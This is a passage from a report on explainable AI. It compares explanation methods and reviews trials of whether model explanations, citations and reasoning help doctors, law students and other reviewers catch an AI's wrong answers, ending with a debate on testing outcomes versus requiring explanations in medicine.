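Methods that explain a finished model, such as SHAP, influence estimates and attribution graphs, don't reduce its accuracy because they don't change it. However, their users can't be sure that the explanations are faithful. Other methods limit what a system can answer or require more computing and more work from people. In the table, loss of coverage includes both questions that a system can't answer and answers that a method can't explain.

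| Method | Loss of accuracy | Loss of coverage | Added computing | Added human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small interpretable model | Often little on structured data | Open-ended language | Little to run, sometimes a hard search to build | Experts define features and limits |
| Structured knowledge base | None beyond errors in the stored facts | Facts that are missing or don't fit the schema | Little | Heavy design and upkeep |
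| Language model with a rule engine or proof checker | Errors in translating the question, though it beat plain retrieval in the central-bank test | Questions nobody can write as formal rules | Several model calls | Experts write and review rules |
| Retrieval with citations | Usually a gain over answering from memory | Facts outside the document collection | Searches and longer prompts | Someone opens the sources |
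| Claim-by-claim checks | None found in one test of five models | Drops statements it can't support | Extra model calls for each claim | Reviewing failed claims |
| Full logs | None | Contain no reasons beyond those the model wrote | Storage | Reading and rerunning them |
| Matching text in training data | None | Reworded facts and closed models | A very large index, then seconds per answer | Judging the matches |
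| Influence estimates | None | Closed models, and unreliable for single answers | Very high | Reading the top documents |
| Counterfactuals, SHAP and LIME | None | Interactions and long texts | From a few runs to millions | Choosing what to change |
| Self-explanations | None if written after the answer | None, since a model can always give reasons | Little | Testing them with changed inputs |
| Attribution graphs | None | Most prompts tried, and closed models | High, to train a replacement model | Hours for a short prompt |
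| Concept-bottleneck model | Unclear at full size | Unnamed concepts, the residual and the earlier layers | About 4% more parameters, plus labelling | Checking concept names |
| Weight-sparse model | None at equal prediction quality, severe on an equal budget | Everything beyond small models and simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times as much | About a day for each circuit |
| Training for checkable reasoning | About half the gain from training in OpenAI's test | Tasks without known answers to train on | Extra training | Reading the steps |
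| Distillation into a self-explaining model | Small in simulation, plus the original's errors | Inputs that don't fit a table | One training run, then a laptop | Auditing the explanations |

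## Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

In nearly every method described so far, the last step is for a person to open the cited filing, read the model's reasons or judge whether a match is meaningful. Even a faithful explanation does little good if that person glances at it and approves a wrong answer. Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting its right ones. An analyst who approves four of a model's five mistakes has an overreliance rate of 80%.

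A fair test compares people who see a model's explanations with people who see only its answers, people working alone, and the model alone. Suppose a bank analyst working alone is right about 70% of customers and a model is right about 90%. If she accepts every answer without reading the explanations, she scores 90%, and the explanations seem to have raised her accuracy by 20 points, though she could have done the same with the answers alone. If she scores 85%, the explanations may have helped her, but the bank would have done better using only the model. Only a score above 90% would show that she and the model do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

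### Explanations that mostly win agreement

Experiments with older kinds of models rarely found that explanations helped people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people and a model were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate than people who saw only the answers. When the model was wrong, people did worse than they would have without the model.

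*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 experiments, including one on lending and one on fraud detection. People with explanations clearly outperformed both people working alone and the model alone in only five. Fok and Weld consider those five the only ones in which the explanation let people verify the answer. Most of the others used weights or highlighted words, which show what affected a model's output but not whether the output is right. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

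Explanations written by language models are more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims and relied too much on the model's explanations when these were wrong. Si and colleagues warn that such explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages.

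The most informative experiment with the general public varied explanations and sources separately. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The explanations gave facts in support of the answer, so they were justifications and not accounts of how a model had reached it. The table shows how often participants answered correctly:

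| What came with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations alone increased agreement in both columns. Sources helped in both, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when the model was wrong. If these rates held, people would do better with sources alone when the model was right less than about 57% of the time, and better with both sources and explanations when it was right more often. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people given both would score about 74%, compared with the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. In practice, they would probably learn to trust such a model more.

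Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. The sources were real and generally accurate, but when participants opened one for a wrong answer, they still reached the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. This difference may simply be because careful people are more likely to open sources.

Visible contradictions in an explanation also helped people catch wrong answers. One explanation answered "yes" to the Brazil question, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 30.3% of responses were correct, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. A bank can't rely on such contradictions, because a better model will probably contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

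### Trials with doctors

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the full test. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

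Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. With the list, radiologists accepted a wrong top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. So the reasoning does not seem to have helped them catch more errors than the plain answer did.

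Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. An analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct still found a benefit from the reasoning. A second analysis found no significant effect, but it included only cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, which left out the cases where the advice differed most. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

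Doctors working with AI often do not outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

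*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study's counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

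In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been readier to see support in a passage. Although the doctors had to read and rate every passage, which few do in ordinary work, citations still misled them. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact needed to answer the question. The study had no group that saw answers without citations, so it doesn't show how much the citations helped overall.

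Training and experience only partly protect professionals from wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 points lower than those who received correct ones, although all were free to ignore the advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. Visual explanations may not prevent such errors. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium*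 summarises, biased recommendations reduced doctors' accuracy, and showing the doctors visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### An assistant for checking debt cases

Results are better for a legal task that mostly consists of finding facts in documents. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, an American court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but it must check the paperwork first. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them entirely.

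One assistant looks for evidence on seven legal requirements. GPT-4.1 first extracts quotations from the file, a program confirms that they appear there, and the model then writes a recommendation from the confirmed quotations. For example, the assistant recommends "Satisfied" for the date of last payment and shows the sentence that gives the date, with a link to the page.

Sixty-six law students reviewed cases, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, which reduced mistakes by nearly half. Students also worked 25.9% faster and made 62% fewer errors on whether the case file proved the size of the debt. They caught 94% of the 18 cases in which creditors had requested more than they first claimed, compared with 61% without the assistant. Of the 11 cases with defects that should have blocked the judgment,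 they caught 82% with the assistant and 73% without it, a difference of one case.

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than students alone or the assistant alone, though the difference from the assistant alone was not statistically significant. They accepted some of the assistant's errors but caught most. Again, no group saw recommendations without quotations. The students had up to ten minutes for each case, while court attorneys spend about four. At the measured speeds, students with the assistant took a little over four minutes to check the seven requirements, so court attorneys might have time to use it.

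Professionals can also give a tool too little weight, and an explanation can't help someone who ignores the output it explains. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, found no sign of overreliance and at most a very modest effect on the judges' decisions. A field trial with 1,891 participants found no effect.

### When is checking worth the effort?

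The law students could confirm a date by reading one quoted sentence instead of searching about 55 pages. A radiologist verifying a model's reasoning must examine the scan again, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this difference in effort explains much of the conflicting evidence. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked.

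One study tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, meaning people's acceptance of an AI's wrong answers. The 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that named the correct exit 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The path made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit alone takes a long time but following a path doesn't. A written list of turns did not help in the medium maze, presumably because following it is tedious. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid people more for correct answers.

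A maze path is an unusually good explanation because following it to the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer correct. But a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists, just as a bad citation doesn't prove that a statement is false.

The same reasoning applies to an analyst who receives a report with 40 cited statements, two of them wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source took 2.11 minutes per question and those who didn't took 1.08, so checking added about a minute. The other times in the table are assumptions, and so is the analyst's ability to recognise every error she checks.

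| What the citation gives her | Minutes per statement | Minutes for all 40 | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation next to the statement | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| A link to a short web page | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| The name of a 100-page filing | 5 | 200 | 100 |

Faced with 200 minutes of checking, she may be tempted to check a few statements and approve the rest. If a better model makes only one mistake in every 100 statements, finding each error takes five times as long, or 50 minutes even with quotations. So people have less reason to check as models improve, although a single undetected error may do as much harm as before. A bank could require her to check every statement that the conclusion depends on, plus a random sample of the others. In the question about Keller, the conclusion depends on four shareholdings and one addition.

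Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A summary is shorter than a highlighted document but not always easier to check, because the reader has to find the original words, which highlighting leaves in view.

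### Explanations designed for action

Some researchers would judge an explanation mainly by whether it helps someone make a better decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that models give people arguments to evaluate instead of final answers. A doctor, for example, would see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and decide for herself. Different models could also argue for different views. The paper still requires explanations to be faithful, because acting on a false one is unsafe.

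The radiology trial gives reason for caution about such designs. A list of five diagnoses with short justifications led to the most overreliance, even though it might seem to encourage independent thought. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looked complete, so radiologists stopped considering other possibilities. But the list gave little evidence against each diagnosis, so the proposal is still worth testing.

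Warning people where to look has better support. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who had only the recommendations. The trial can't show which part of the warning worked. The light also gives no reasons, and it could stay green if all the models made the same mistake.

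Forcing people to think has had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which measures such as delaying the explanation reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers, so there was no significant gain overall.

Other ideas have had less testing. *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, by Reinhard, Li and colleagues, describes a tool for customer-support staff with seven features, including similar past cases, a confidence score, and prompts for missing details such as a software version. Eight people thought aloud while trying it, which can show whether the features make sense to users but not whether they prevent mistakes. Chanda and colleagues suggest telling doctors whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. That addresses the error the doctors in their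 study made, but the system would have to tell the two apart correctly.

### Should medicine test outcomes instead?

If explanations often fail to help, hospitals could instead rely on trials of whether a model's advice is good for patients. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience and trials can show that a treatment works even when nobody can explain why. Many treatments that were justified by medical theory also later proved useless or harmful. London therefore thinks that demanding explainable models at the expense of accuracy could harm patients. He would instead require careful testing of each model for a specific use, and limit it to that use.

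Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heatmap on a chest X-ray doesn't show whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia in the marked area or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and she will tend to assume the model responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients as the main safeguard. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults in a model, but not for justifying its advice on one patient.

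The trials described above mostly support their doubts about explanations for single decisions. But the kind of outcome test matters. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. The pattern would have improved the model's score on similar records, but using the model to decide whom to send home could have been fatal. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. A trial with real patients might also have revealed it, but only after some of them were harmed.

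Outside medicine, the necessary tests often don't exist. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI and finds that they call for evidence nobody has, such as error rates and lists of tasks to avoid. Legal aid programmes have to track their own error rates, and judges have to improvise tests.

The main objection to relying on averages is that they don't identify which individuals a model gets wrong. Suppose a trial shows that a model recommends the right dose for 960 of 1,000 patients. That is a good reason for a hospital to use it, but the trial gives the same estimate of a 4% risk of error for every patient. If the model shows that it based a patient's dose on a kidney result from 2019, her doctor can see that a newer result exists. Similarly, a borrower who is refused a loan can spot a wrong income if the model shows the figure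 it used.

London could reply that a drug trial doesn't identify which patients a drug will fail either. But a doctor can watch how her patient responds and change the treatment, while a refused borrower never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. The case for individual explanations is therefore strongest where nobody will later see the outcome. That case also depends on the explanation containing something the patient or borrower can check, such as a date or an income, rather than just a fluent paragraph about her "overall risk profile".

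Hospitals can test explanations the same way they can test the advice itself. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. They want trials to report separately what happens when the doctor and the system disagree, especially when the system is wrong. A trial would need enough wrong answers from the system to measure this well, and it should include a group that sees the same answers without explanations.
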